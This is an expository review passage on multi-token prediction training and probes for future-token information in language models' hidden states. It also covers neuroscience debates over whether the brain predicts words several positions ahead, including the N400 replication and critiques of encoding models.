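In multi-token prediction (MTP), a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. Gloeckle and colleagues brought the method to large language models in 2024. Their design has a shared trunk, which is an ordinary stack of transformer layers, and a separate head for each distance. Let hₜ be the trunk's output at position t, and pₖ the distribution from the head for distance k. With n heads, the loss is

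L = −Σₜ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | hₜ)

in the form that *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) gives. Setting n = 1 gives ordinary training.

When a model is trained in the ordinary way on "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", an error on "York" can't affect the vector after the last layer at "in", because no later position reads that vector. Under multi-token prediction (MTP), the same vector has to lead to "New", "York" and "City", so errors on all three affect it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* that a single representation has to support all the targets. Storing "York" at "in" is no longer pre-caching in the strict sense under MTP, since it lowers the loss at "in" itself.

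How much information the vector must contain depends on the head. A linear head uses only that vector. In Gloeckle and colleagues' main design, each head is a transformer layer, which can also attend to the trunk's vectors at earlier positions and may get the information it needs from the one at "Garden". In DeepSeek-V3's module, as Teoh and colleagues describe it, a linear layer combines each hidden state with the embedding of the following token, and a transformer layer then processes the resulting sequence. To predict "York", this module can use "New" and the earlier positions as well as the vector at "in", so that vector only needs to supply the information the other inputs lack.

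Many current models are trained to predict several tokens at once, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (Teoh, 2026, *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*). One attraction is speculative decoding, in which a drafter that uses little compute proposes several tokens and the full model checks them all in one run. Findings about GPT-J or other models trained to predict only the next token may not hold for these newer models.

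### A route that next-token training misses

One argument for MTP comes from the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan devised in 2024. In a path-star graph, several arms lead away from one centre. The model receives a list of connections, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example:

5→2, 7→3, 8→1, 2→6, 7→5, 3→8; start 7, goal 1

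The two arms are 7→3→8→1 and 7→5→2→6, so the model should write 3, 8, 1.

| Node to write | How a model can find it, given the correct path so far |
|---|---|
| 3 | Trace the route back from the goal (1, then 8, then 3), or guess between 3 and 5 |
| 8 | Look up the only connection that leaves 3 |
| 1 | Look up the only connection that leaves 8, or copy the goal |

During training, the model always receives the correct path so far, whatever it predicted. It can therefore predict every node after the first correctly by looking up one connection. When it later writes a path of its own, it guesses the first node and then follows that arm to its end, which is often the wrong one. It succeeds half the time with two arms and about 14% of the time with seven.

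The model still incurs a loss on the first node but learns little from it. Working out that 8 comes before 1 doesn't help the model choose between 3 and 5 until it has traced the last step too. Teoh and colleagues relate this to the difficulty of learning parity, where a count that omits one digit doesn't help predict the answer.

With MTP, the model also has to predict 8 (k = 2) and 1 (k = 3) at the centre. It can copy the 1 from the prompt, find the 8 one step back from the 1, and find the 3 one step back from the 8. Each correct prediction lowers the loss, even if the others are wrong.

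In practice this isn't always enough. Teoh and colleagues trained models on 200,000 graphs with node labels from 1 to 100. They used graphs of three shapes, with two, five or seven arms, and made sure the extra predictions reached the goal. Neither MTP nor a related method that predicts the tokens jointly solved all three shapes. Earlier studies had reported better results for some of these methods, but they used fewer labels and generated new graphs for every training step, so the amount of data seems to matter as well as the objective.

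A fixed-size memory doesn't solve the problem either. Mamba, a recurrent network with such a memory, succeeded considerably more often on graphs with five arms when Teoh and colleagues added their own training objective.

### Belief-state and next-latent training

Two other objectives aim to put everything relevant to the future into one vector. The Belief State Transformer, from Hu and colleagues, consists of two networks. One reads the start of a text forwards, the other reads the end of it backwards, and the model predicts the tokens at both edges of the gap between them. If f is the vector for tokens 1 to t, and b the vector for tokens s to the end, the loss is

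−log p(xₜ₊₁ | f, b) − log p(xₛ₋₁ | f, b)

The model has to predict "New" and "York" when given "Madison Square Garden is located in" as the start and "City" as the end. Training combines each start with many different ends, so f has to be useful for all of them. The number of combinations grows with the square of the text's length. Even using a tenth of the combinations, this method trained at less than a third of the speed of the next one.

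That next method is Teoh and colleagues' objective, NextLat, in which a small network g predicts the next final vector from the current one and the next token:

ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The loss penalises the distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and the true hₜ₊₁, and the difference between the token predictions made from them. In the example, g has to turn the vector at "in" and the token "New" into the vector at "New", from which the model predicts "York". The vector at "in" must therefore hold any information needed to predict "York" that the token "New" doesn't provide, which is what the conditional measure in the section on baselines was designed to detect. The vector at "New" must in turn help predict the vector at "York", so the requirement passes back from token to token. The gradient doesn't flow into the target vector, which keeps training from simply making later vectors easier to predict.

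### Probes up to 20 tokens ahead

Teoh and colleagues compared these objectives on TinyStories, using eight-layer models with 768-dimensional hidden states. They froze each model and trained 20 linear probes on it, one for each distance k from 1 to 20. They plotted each probe's loss relative to that of a probe on an ordinary model.

The probes predicted the next token (k = 1) clearly less well on the models with MTP, joint prediction or belief-state training than on the ordinary model. With MTP and joint prediction, they also got sharply worse as the distance grew. Probes on the NextLat model matched those on the ordinary model at k = 1 and were the best at predicting distant tokens, up to k = 20, whether training covered one step ahead or eight.

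These probes trained on far more data than the ones Ma and Rui used when they found no signal at k = 8. The vocabulary had only 1,000 tokens, so each probe had about 768,000 weights, and it trained on roughly 1.3 billion positions, counting repeats. The stories are also simple and repetitive. Comparing the training objectives is more informative than looking at any single curve, because what a probe learns about the stories themselves helps it about equally on every model.

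### Why the layer matters

In the ordinary model and NextLat, the probes read the vector after the last layer, but in the MTP model they read the trunk's output before it branches into the heads. The MTP model's next-token head is another transformer layer, so the probe reads a vector that the model hasn't finished turning into a next-token prediction. This may explain part of MTP's deficit at k = 1.

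It can't explain all of it, because complete MTP models also predict the next token less well. Teoh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity was 10.52 for the ordinary model and 10.90 for a model that also predicted the token at k = 2. NextLat reached 10.83, so at this size it also predicted the next token less well than the ordinary model.

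Comparing models only at the last layer puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage for later tokens. *Future Lens* got its best results at k = 2 from the middle layers of GPT-J, and Mehra and colleagues suspected that late layers discard information about later tokens. Some of the information that MTP or NextLat puts in the last layer may therefore already be present in an ordinary model's earlier layers. Fitting probes at every layer of both models and comparing the best results would show how much information the training adds.

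Applying a next-token loss at earlier depths may also make future tokens easier to decode there. Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, study models that pass each token through the same block of layers several times, with a next-token loss after the early passes as well as the last. They argue that this encourages early hidden states to carry information about future tokens, even though no pass has to output anything beyond the next token.

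### Larger models and web text

Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, ran linear probes on the last layer of models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on educational web pages. MTP generally improved the prediction of later tokens and worsened that of the next one, most of all in the designs with transformer layers as heads. To compare methods, they divided the loss in next-token quality by the gain in accuracy on later tokens:

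anticipation cost = (increase in bits per byte at k = 1) / (gain in accuracy at k > 1)

The paper's own method did best. It uses a small network to predict, from the last vector, the model's layer-16 hidden states a few positions later, without receiving the tokens in between. Four of its variants took the top four places, followed by MTP with linear heads. That order fits the idea that a head with no access to other positions forces the model to put more information into the single vector.

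This ratio can be misleading, though. A method called Future Summaries scored about a hundred times worse than the best variant, although its complete model predicted the next token almost as well as the ordinary one. Its score is probably poor because it gained very little on later tokens, not because it got much worse at predicting the next one.

NextLat also provides evidence about single vectors that doesn't come from probes. Its small network can draft text by repeatedly predicting the next vector and choosing a token from it. The network has no attention, so its only information about the earlier text comes from one hidden state. The full model accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens after the next one on Wikipedia text, and 2.83 on code. These figures also depend on what the network has learned about common phrases, just as the results of the learned-prompt decoder in *Future Lens*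 depended on the later layers of GPT-J.

### SEED: looking ahead from the last two layers

In *SEED*, Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, treating its first 26 layers as an encoder and its last two as a drafter. An additional loss trains the drafter to predict tokens in blocks of ten. The drafter can attend to information that has passed through the encoder for tokens before the block, but it receives only plain embeddings for tokens within the block. Positions before the block therefore have to hold information that helps predict up to ten tokens ahead.

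In both runs that Lin and colleagues compared, linear probes predicted distant tokens more accurately from the SEED model's encoder than from the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. Both models were trained on GSM8K, a set of worked solutions to school maths problems, so the result may not extend to more open-ended text.

Lin and colleagues also measured how similar the two models' hidden states were. The early and middle layers hardly differed, and the largest change was near layer 26, where the encoder ends and the drafter begins. Extra training on later tokens thus seems to change mainly the layers near where the additional loss applies.

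### Three digits at the equals sign

A controlled experiment with arithmetic shows how closely hidden states can follow what a model is trained to output at each position. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231 = 578. Some models had to output the sum as one token, and others as three separate digits in reverse order (8, then 7, then 5).

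Linear probes then read the hidden state at the equals sign. In models that wrote the sum as one token, all three digits were decodable by the last layer. In models that wrote separate digits, only the 8 was decodable, and the other two stayed near chance at every layer. This pattern held however the models received the input numbers. The text up to the equals sign determines the whole sum, but the models computed only the part they had to write next.

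With the digits in normal order, the result changed. To write the 5 in 578, a model must know whether 47 + 31 produces a carry, so it has to process the later digits first. These are the last-layer probe accuracies for two kinds of model that wrote separate digits:

| Model's input | Digit | Reverse order | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Separate digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
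| Whole numbers | Second | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers | Third | 18% | 56% |

Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as support for breadcrumbs, because the models need the carry to write the current digit. But a probe that could detect only whether there is a carry would guess the tens digit correctly about 19% of the time. The 69% accuracy therefore suggests that some models also represent the sum of the tens, presumably as a step towards finding the carry.

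Computing everything at once was harder to learn. Models that received and wrote separate digits reached 100% accuracy, while those that received and wrote whole numbers averaged 85%, even among the best training runs.

### What ordinary models can already do with added tokens

*Your LLM Knows the Future* (Samragh, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary models already encode information about several future tokens. The researchers added placeholder tokens after the question "what is two plus two?" Each token of the answer, "two plus two equals four", ranked among the model's top 200 predictions at those positions. Fine-tuning with special mask tokens moved the correct tokens into the top ten. This is only one example, and most of the answer repeats the question, so the top-200 result is weak evidence for the claim.

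Samragh and colleagues made the method practical by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model to predict eight additional tokens, which let it generate code and maths nearly five times as fast. The weights they added are active only at the mask tokens, so ordinary next-token predictions stay the same.

*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* predicts multiple tokens without any training. Its mask token is the average of the prompt's embeddings. In the Madison example, the mask would replace "New", and the model's output there would be the guess for "York". On 100 creative-writing prompts, the mask's hidden state grew more similar to the true next token's hidden state from about layer 15 of Llama 3.2 3B. In the late layers, their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) averaged about 0.45 when the guess was right and 0.35 when it was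 wrong.

These results show that a model can often produce a later token before it has the one in between, but not that any single hidden state contained the later token. A mask has its own position, and at every layer it can attend to the vectors at "Madison", "Square", "Garden" and all the other words. The model may therefore work out "York" at the mask, even if the vector at "in" contains nothing about it. In effect, the mask gives the model another run of its layers with the next token unknown, so this method is closer to Mehra and colleagues' text-based prediction than to a probe.

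In looped models, Suleymanzade and colleagues' drafter starts before the model has finished processing the newest token. The masks attend to the finished vectors of all the earlier tokens, and access to these made generation up to 1.3 times as fast. To test one hidden state with this method, researchers would have to block the mask's attention to every other position.

### Does more information about the future improve the output?

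Multi-token prediction (MTP) helps most on tasks where an early choice depends on a later result. In Countdown, a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. To make 23 from 14, 83, 88 and 91, it can write 83 − 14 = 69, 91 − 88 = 3 and 69 / 3 = 23. The first subtraction is useful only because 69 can later be divided by 3 to give 23. Teoh and colleagues found that most false equations came at the last step, where models wrote the target as the result even though the arithmetic didn't produce it.

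The table compares ordinary training with MTP in three studies. The figures are percentages except for perplexity, where lower is better.

| Study | Test | Ordinary | MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Countdown | 33.1 | 57.3 |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | Countdown | 46.4 | 58.1 |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | 22 general benchmarks | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| Teoh, 1.2 billion parameters | Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 |
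| Teoh, 1.2 billion parameters | Eight general benchmarks | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Teoh, after fine-tuning | Code, at least one success in 64 tries | 39.0 | 40.9 |
| Teoh, after fine-tuning | School maths (GSM8K) | 47.7 | 48.6 |
| Teoh, after fine-tuning | Competition maths (MATH-500) | 24.8 | 23.2 |

Both Countdown results for MTP come from models trained to predict about eight tokens ahead, and shorter horizons helped less. MTP brought no gain on general benchmarks. Gloeckle and colleagues had already found that MTP hurts models below about three billion parameters, so results from small models may not hold for the models that companies now train this way.

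Jiang and colleagues added multi-token prediction (MTP) to existing models by fine-tuning. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the average score over six tasks rose from 53.7 to 54.6, but the difference on each task was smaller than the base model's standard deviation between runs.

A model doesn't reliably produce better output when its hidden states contain more decodable information about later tokens. Czinczoll and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the hidden states at different positions from becoming too similar. Probes then predicted later tokens more accurately, but language modelling got worse. In SEED, accuracy on GSM8K was 56.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. It rose to 59.1% when the drafting loss had half the weight of the ordinary loss, then fell to 57.1% at equal weight and 55.1% at double weight. Lin and colleagues attribute SEED's gains to planning ahead, but if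 they are right, increasing the pressure to look ahead helped only up to a point.

Some of MTP's cost may also have nothing to do with storing information about the future. Let p be a head's prediction for a later token, q the model's own next-token prediction for it once it has read the words in between, and x the token that actually comes, written as a vector with a single 1. Teoh splits the head's error into two parts:

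p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part moves the head towards what the model itself will predict. The second contains the randomness of the text, which no head can predict, and accounted for about 80% of the MTP gradient that reached the trunk. When Teoh removed that part from the updates to the trunk and heads, the 1.2-billion-parameter model's perplexity improved from 10.89 to 10.74 and its average benchmark score from 56.8% to 57.3%. This reversed about half of the increase in perplexity that MTP had caused.

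None of these experiments tests whether the information that probes decode causes the improvement in output. Researchers could test this by removing the directions the probes use from an MTP-trained model's hidden states and checking whether the model's advantage on Countdown disappears.

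## Does the human brain predict several words ahead, and what do language models show about it?

People anticipate what they are about to read or hear, but the evidence that the brain represents specific words several positions ahead is weak. The best-known estimate, about eight words ahead, comes from a study that used GPT-2 to predict brain scans. That result may instead reflect richer information about words the listener has already heard, and a later study with faster recordings did not find the effect.

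### "An" when the reader expects "a kite"

Some anticipation is easy to observe. *Everyday Language Exposure Shapes Prediction of Specific Words in Listening Comprehension* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked at a scene with a boy, a cake and some inedible objects. They looked at the cake more often when they heard "The boy will eat" than when they heard "The boy will move". But they could already see the cake, so they didn't have to come up with the word themselves.

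DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, tested prediction without pictures. Thirty-two people read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite", one word at a time. When other people continued the sentence after "fly", 86% chose "a", and after "fly a", 89% chose "kite". Some readers saw "an airplane" instead of "a kite". "A" and "an" mean the same thing, so if "an" causes difficulty here, the reader was probably expecting a word that starts with a consonant. When the reader is at "fly", that word is two positions ahead (k = 2).

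The measure was the N400, a negative voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller for words that are easier to process. DeLong and colleagues found a smaller N400 for more probable nouns and for more probable articles. They concluded that readers activate words in advance, and activate more probable words more strongly. The article result is better evidence of prediction, because a probable noun may simply be easier to fit into the sentence once the reader has seen it.

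The original analysis was fragile. It sorted 2,560 readings into ten groups by the word's probability, averaged the N400 within each group, and correlated those averages with the groups' average probabilities. The correlation at one central electrode was 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.92. One group held 37.5% of the data and another about 4%, yet both counted equally in the correlation.

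Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment with 334 readers in nine laboratories. They estimated how much the voltage changes, in microvolts, as a word's probability goes from 0% to 100%:

| Word | Approximate effect in 2005 | Effect in the replication | 95% interval |
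|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 1.25 | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.67 |
| Noun | 3.5 | 2.22 | 1.76 to 2.69 |

The noun effect was clear, but the article effect of 0.29 was not statistically significant. Even that figure is doubtful, because the researchers found a similar difference of 0.16 just before the article appeared, when the article can't have caused it. Correcting for a longer stretch of activity before the article reduced the effect to 0.14. The readers did know the rule, since phrases such as "a apple" produced a clear response in a control experiment.

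The article effect may still exist but be smaller. Another group reanalysed the data using the logarithm of the article's probability and found a significant effect (p = 0.015). *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* gives some reason to use the logarithm, because it found that reading slows in proportion to the drop in log probability, even between probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. But the reanalysis was one of several that the group tried on data it had already seen.

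A reader could also expect "kite" and not be surprised by "an", because the sentence might continue with "an old kite". Nieuwland and colleagues report that only about a third of the articles "a" and "an" in large text collections come directly before a noun. Spanish offers a better test, because an article has to match the noun's gender even when adjectives come between them. Some studies of gender-marked articles found effects, though not always of the same kind and only when the noun was very predictable. Readers may therefore anticipate a noun's meaning and gender without predicting its exact position or first sound.

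### Encoding models

Researchers write the sentences for such experiments so that one noun is easy to predict, but ordinary speech is rarely that predictable. To study prediction in natural stories, they need a numerical description of every word in its context, which a language model's hidden states provide.

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from such a description. Researchers record a person's brain activity during a story and run the language model on the transcript. They then fit a linear map W from the hidden states X to the activity Y at one place in the brain. Finally, they apply the map to a part of the recording that they left out of the fitting, and calculate

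R(X) = corr(WX, Y)

This correlation, often called the brain score, is 1 if the predicted and recorded activity rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Like a probe, an encoding model can succeed because of regularities that the regression itself learned.

*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, to scan 304 people as they listened to spoken stories. Each person listened for 26 minutes on average, and the 27 stories lasted between 7 and 56 minutes. With hidden states from the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers, the average score was highest in the temporal lobe, at 0.23. That is about 60% of the best score possible given the noise in the scans, as estimated from how well other listeners' scans predicted the same activity.

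### How to compute a forecast score

Caucheteux and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states for later words improve the prediction of present brain activity. They combined seven later words into a "forecast window" that ends d words after the present one. Suppose a listener hears the kite sentence, the present word is "so" and d is 8. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on the transcript and save its layer-8 vector of 768 numbers at every word.
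2. Join the vectors for the words two to eight positions after "so", which are "boy went outside to fly a kite". This gives 5,376 numbers.
3. Do the same for every other word in the stories. Add up the values for words that fall within the same 1.5-second scan, and include delays of up to 9 seconds, because blood flow responds slowly.
4. Reduce the present vectors and the forecast windows separately to 20 components each.
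5. Fit one regression with only the present vectors and another with the windows added. Test both on the part of the recording left out of the fitting, repeating this until each fifth has served as the test.
6. Subtract the first correlation from the second.

As a formula, with ⊕ for joining two vectors and X̃(d) for the window, the forecast score is

F(d) = R(X ⊕ X̃(d)) − R(X)

For example, if the correlation were 0.100 without the windows and 0.123 with them, the forecast score would be 0.023, an improvement of 23%. Caucheteux and colleagues found an average improvement of 23% at the best distance, d = 8. Eight words take 3.15 seconds at the stories' average pace.

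The peak at d = 8 comes from a window of seven words, so it doesn't show that the brain predicts the eighth word in particular. The windows also contain the words the speaker actually said next, not a listener's guesses.

The best distance varied only slightly across the cortex. It was 0.9 words longer in the inferior frontal gyrus than in the front part of the superior temporal sulcus. Deeper GPT-2 layers gave the best forecasts in regions associated with abstract meaning, such as the angular gyrus, while earlier layers gave the best forecasts in the auditory cortex.

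They also separated grammar from meaning. For each word, they generated ten continuations with the same grammatical structure as the real one but different content, and averaged GPT-2's vectors over them. The average represents the grammar, and the rest of the original vector represents the meaning. The forecast score peaked at eight words for meaning and five for grammar. However, distant grammatical windows made the prediction worse than no window, so the data don't show a long-range forecast of grammar.

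### Prediction or richer features?

A window can improve the score even if the brain predicts nothing. GPT-2 computes its vector for "kite" from all the text up to that word, including "so" and everything before it. The seven added vectors therefore provide more information about words the listener has already heard, as well as about later ones.

In one control, adding random vectors didn't improve the score, so the gain isn't just the result of a larger regression. In another, replacing the real later words with words that GPT-2 generated gave a similar but smaller gain. GPT-2 generates those words from the text so far, so this gain doesn't depend on information about what the speaker will actually say. It could mean that listeners make guesses similar to GPT-2's, or that the brain holds a detailed representation of the past, which eight vectors describe better than one.

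Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, make a more general objection. Earlier studies had found that language representations which predict the next word well also predict brain activity well, and some had taken this as evidence that the brain itself works by predicting words. Antonello and Huth collected 97 representations from language models, translation systems and other programs, and used each one to predict fMRI scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. They then compared each representation's brain score with three other measures:

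| What the representation is good at predicting | Correlation with its brain score |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other representations, on average | 0.86 |
| The hidden states of an English-to-German translation system | 0.78 |

The earlier studies' reasoning, applied to the last row, would imply that the brain understands English by translating it into German, although none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose that training on next-word prediction is one of many ways to discover generally useful features of language, and that these features explain the match with the brain.

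They also compared GPT-2's layers. The last layer is best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain some activity that earlier layers don't. But it added nothing significant to what the ninth layer explained anywhere in the cortex. This is evidence that the brain doesn't represent next-word predictions in the form that GPT-2's last layer does. It is weaker evidence against the brain predicting further ahead, since the token at k = 2 was easiest to recover from the middle layers of GPT-J.

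Antonello and Huth accept that the gain from later words is real, but argue that information the brain computes for some other purpose can also be useful for predicting what comes next. This is the breadcrumbs account applied to the brain. They claim only that encoding models haven't shown that the brain makes predictions, not that it makes none.

One possible reply is that the brain predicts concepts rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but too vague to test, and they ask its supporters to say which measurements would contradict it. Caucheteux and colleagues' version is partly testable, because it specifies how far ahead the brain predicts and what kind of representation it predicts. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict both the next word and the layer-8 vector that the original GPT-2 produces eight words ahead. The ​fine-tuned model's vectors matched activity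 in frontal and parietal regions over 2% better than those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned only to predict the next word.

This experiment avoids one weakness of the forecast windows because the fine-tuned model reads only the words up to the current one. But training a model to predict distant vectors probably also strengthens features that change slowly, such as the topic. The improvement could therefore come from a better description of the topic, which a listener needs to understand the current sentence.

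### Brain activity before a word begins

By the time blood flow responds to "so", the listener has usually heard "kite" as well. Electrical recordings are much faster, so they can show what the brain is doing before a word begins.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded brain activity from nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast, using electrodes that doctors had placed on their brains. For each electrode, the researchers fitted a separate encoding model at each time point from before a word's onset to after it. They mostly used GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. The GloVe vectors predicted activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, or a little over two words ahead at the podcast's average pace. GPT-2's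 vectors did so up to 4 seconds before, but they also contain information about the preceding text, so they should predict activity that earlier words caused.

When another 50 people read the transcript and guessed each next word, they were right 28% of the time. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated strongly (0.79) with the probability GPT-2 gave that word.

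Because neighbouring words are related, Goldstein and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they replaced the GloVe vectors with a random vector for each distinct word and removed repeated word pairs. In the other, they subtracted from each word's vector the information it shared with the previous word's vector. Brain activity before a word's onset remained predictable in both cases.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested words that GPT-2 guessed wrongly. For example, its top guess after "our story begins deep in the" is "ocean", but the speaker says "rainforest". Before such a word was spoken, brain activity matched GPT-2's guess better than it matched the actual word, and afterwards it matched the word people heard. They conclude that the brain continually predicts the next word.

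*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) offers another explanation, that relations between the words themselves can make brain activity before a word look like a prediction of it. In a story about Sherlock Holmes, for example, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock". A regression that receives the vector for "Holmes" can therefore learn to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener expects nothing.

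The researchers tested this on systems that can't predict anything. One was the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. They used each word's vector to predict the sound before the word began, as Goldstein and colleagues had done with brain activity. The predictions worked, and in natural speech they were more accurate when the coming word was more predictable. Goldstein and colleagues had treated both results as signs of prediction in the brain. The same patterns appeared when the researchers predicted the vectors of earlier words instead of sounds, and when they used the sound of the original podcast.

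The earlier controls didn't solve the problem. Removing repeated word pairs leaves other regularities, such as the tendency of nouns to follow articles and prepositions. Subtracting the previous word's information from a word's vector removes the overlap between the two words' vectors, but what remains still identifies the word, so the regression can still learn which sounds or brain responses tend to come before it.

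Schönmann and colleagues also analysed recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Three people listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, and their brain activity before a word began was easier to predict when the word was more predictable. In a second set of recordings, with 27 people and computer-generated speech, predictability made no reliable difference to either the brain activity or the sound. The match between the brain and sound results fits their explanation, although the second set also had far less data per person.

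The objection may also apply to the words GPT-2 guessed wrongly. GPT-2 chose "ocean" because of the words before it, notably "deep", so "ocean" is probably more closely related to those words than "rainforest" is. A regression could then use the vector for "ocean" to reconstruct the brain's response to "deep". Repeating the test on the sound of the podcast would show whether this happens.

### The forecast score with faster recordings

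In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the forecast score to the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and to the podcast data from the nine patients. If the brain represents the next word while hearing the present one, adding the next word's vector should help at once. It helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the present word began. The words were 230 to 240 milliseconds apart on average, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Vectors for words further ahead also helped only once the listener had heard those words, whereas vectors for past words helped immediately.

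Azizpour and colleagues suggest that fMRI gives a different result because it combines activity over several seconds and because Caucheteux and colleagues pooled the words within each scan. The fMRI gain might then reflect an expectation about the passage's general meaning rather than particular words. Azizpour and colleagues say this possibility needs more research. Their own recordings come from only twelve people, compared with 304 in the fMRI study, but they can separate one word from the next, and the MEG data include many hours per person.

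They also tested whether activity before a word resembles the later response to it. An encoding model fitted to activity about 300 milliseconds after the word's onset, when the response was strongest, could predict pre-onset activity only from shortly before the word began. At most 400 milliseconds of the apparent prediction, less than two words, could be an early version of that response. But the brain's representation of a word also kept changing after onset. If a prediction takes a different form from the response to the word itself, this test would miss it.

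The two critical studies disagree about what explains the rest of the activity before word onset. Azizpour and colleagues could still predict it after removing the information that each word's vector shared with the previous eight words, so they reject correlated word vectors as the explanation. But Schönmann and colleagues showed, in a test on speech sounds, that this kind of correction can fail, so relations between neighbouring words remain a likely explanation. Both groups agree that Goldstein and colleagues' method doesn't establish that the brain activates a word before the listener hears it.

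### Many levels, but mostly the next word

There is better evidence that the brain responds to how predictable each word is. In *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022) measured this response after the start of each word, using EEG recordings from 19 people and MEG recordings from three others as they listened to audiobooks. They used GPT-2 to calculate each word's surprisal.

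The researchers compared three explanations of the recordings. The first included only factors such as word frequency, sound and how well a word's meaning fits the context. The second added a response to improbable words, but only where the context strongly suggested a particular continuation. The third added surprisal for every word, and it predicted brain activity best. More surprising words produced a response similar to the N400. The listeners therefore seem to constantly form graded expectations, not just when the next word is obvious.

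Heilbron and colleagues then divided GPT-2's prediction into separate predictions of the next word's part of speech, meaning and individual speech sounds. Errors in each explained some brain activity that errors in the others didn't, in partly different regions. In one of the three people with MEG recordings, the result for speech sounds was marginal.

These levels all concern the next word (k = 1), so the study supports prediction at several levels of detail but doesn't show prediction several words ahead. Because it measures responses after the word, it also doesn't show what the brain represented beforehand. Heilbron also co-wrote the critique of activity before onset. He and his colleagues still regard language comprehension as predictive, and question only whether encoding models can reveal the predictions directly.

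The differences that Caucheteux and colleagues found across the cortex may also reflect how much past text each region uses, since a region can use a long stretch of past text to predict only the next word. In *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the next word of a story using context at five time scales. In fMRI scans, surprisal at these scales matched activity at successive points along a pathway from the temporal to the parietal lobe. The pattern was clearest when the networks updated their longer-term context only at the boundaries between events. Forecast windows could improve the fit more in regions that integrate more of the past, because the windows also contain information about the past.

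The brain may still anticipate general properties of a word before it appears. *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* describes an experiment in which people read sentences that led them to expect a word for either a living thing or an object. Before the expected word appeared, patterns of electrical activity in the brain were more alike for pairs of sentences that led to living things than for pairs that led to objects. Azizpour and colleagues point out that the experiment needed a one-second pause before the word, which may have encouraged readers to guess deliberately.

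### What would be better evidence?

Schönmann and colleagues suggest using the speech itself as a baseline, just as probes are compared with a text-only baseline. If brain activity before a word carried more information about it than the preceding speech does, the difference could be a sign of prediction. The MEG recordings didn't show this extra information, but they are noisy, and electrodes on the brain's surface might give a clearer result.

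Antonello (2026) calls for experiments that intervene, because encoding models only measure correlation, in a commentary on that study titled *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* Such experiments are much harder in people than in language models. Researchers can replace the hidden state at a line break in Gemma 3 27B and see the next rhyme change, but they have no way to replace a listener's brain activity at "fly" with the activity from another sentence and check whether the listener still expects a kite.
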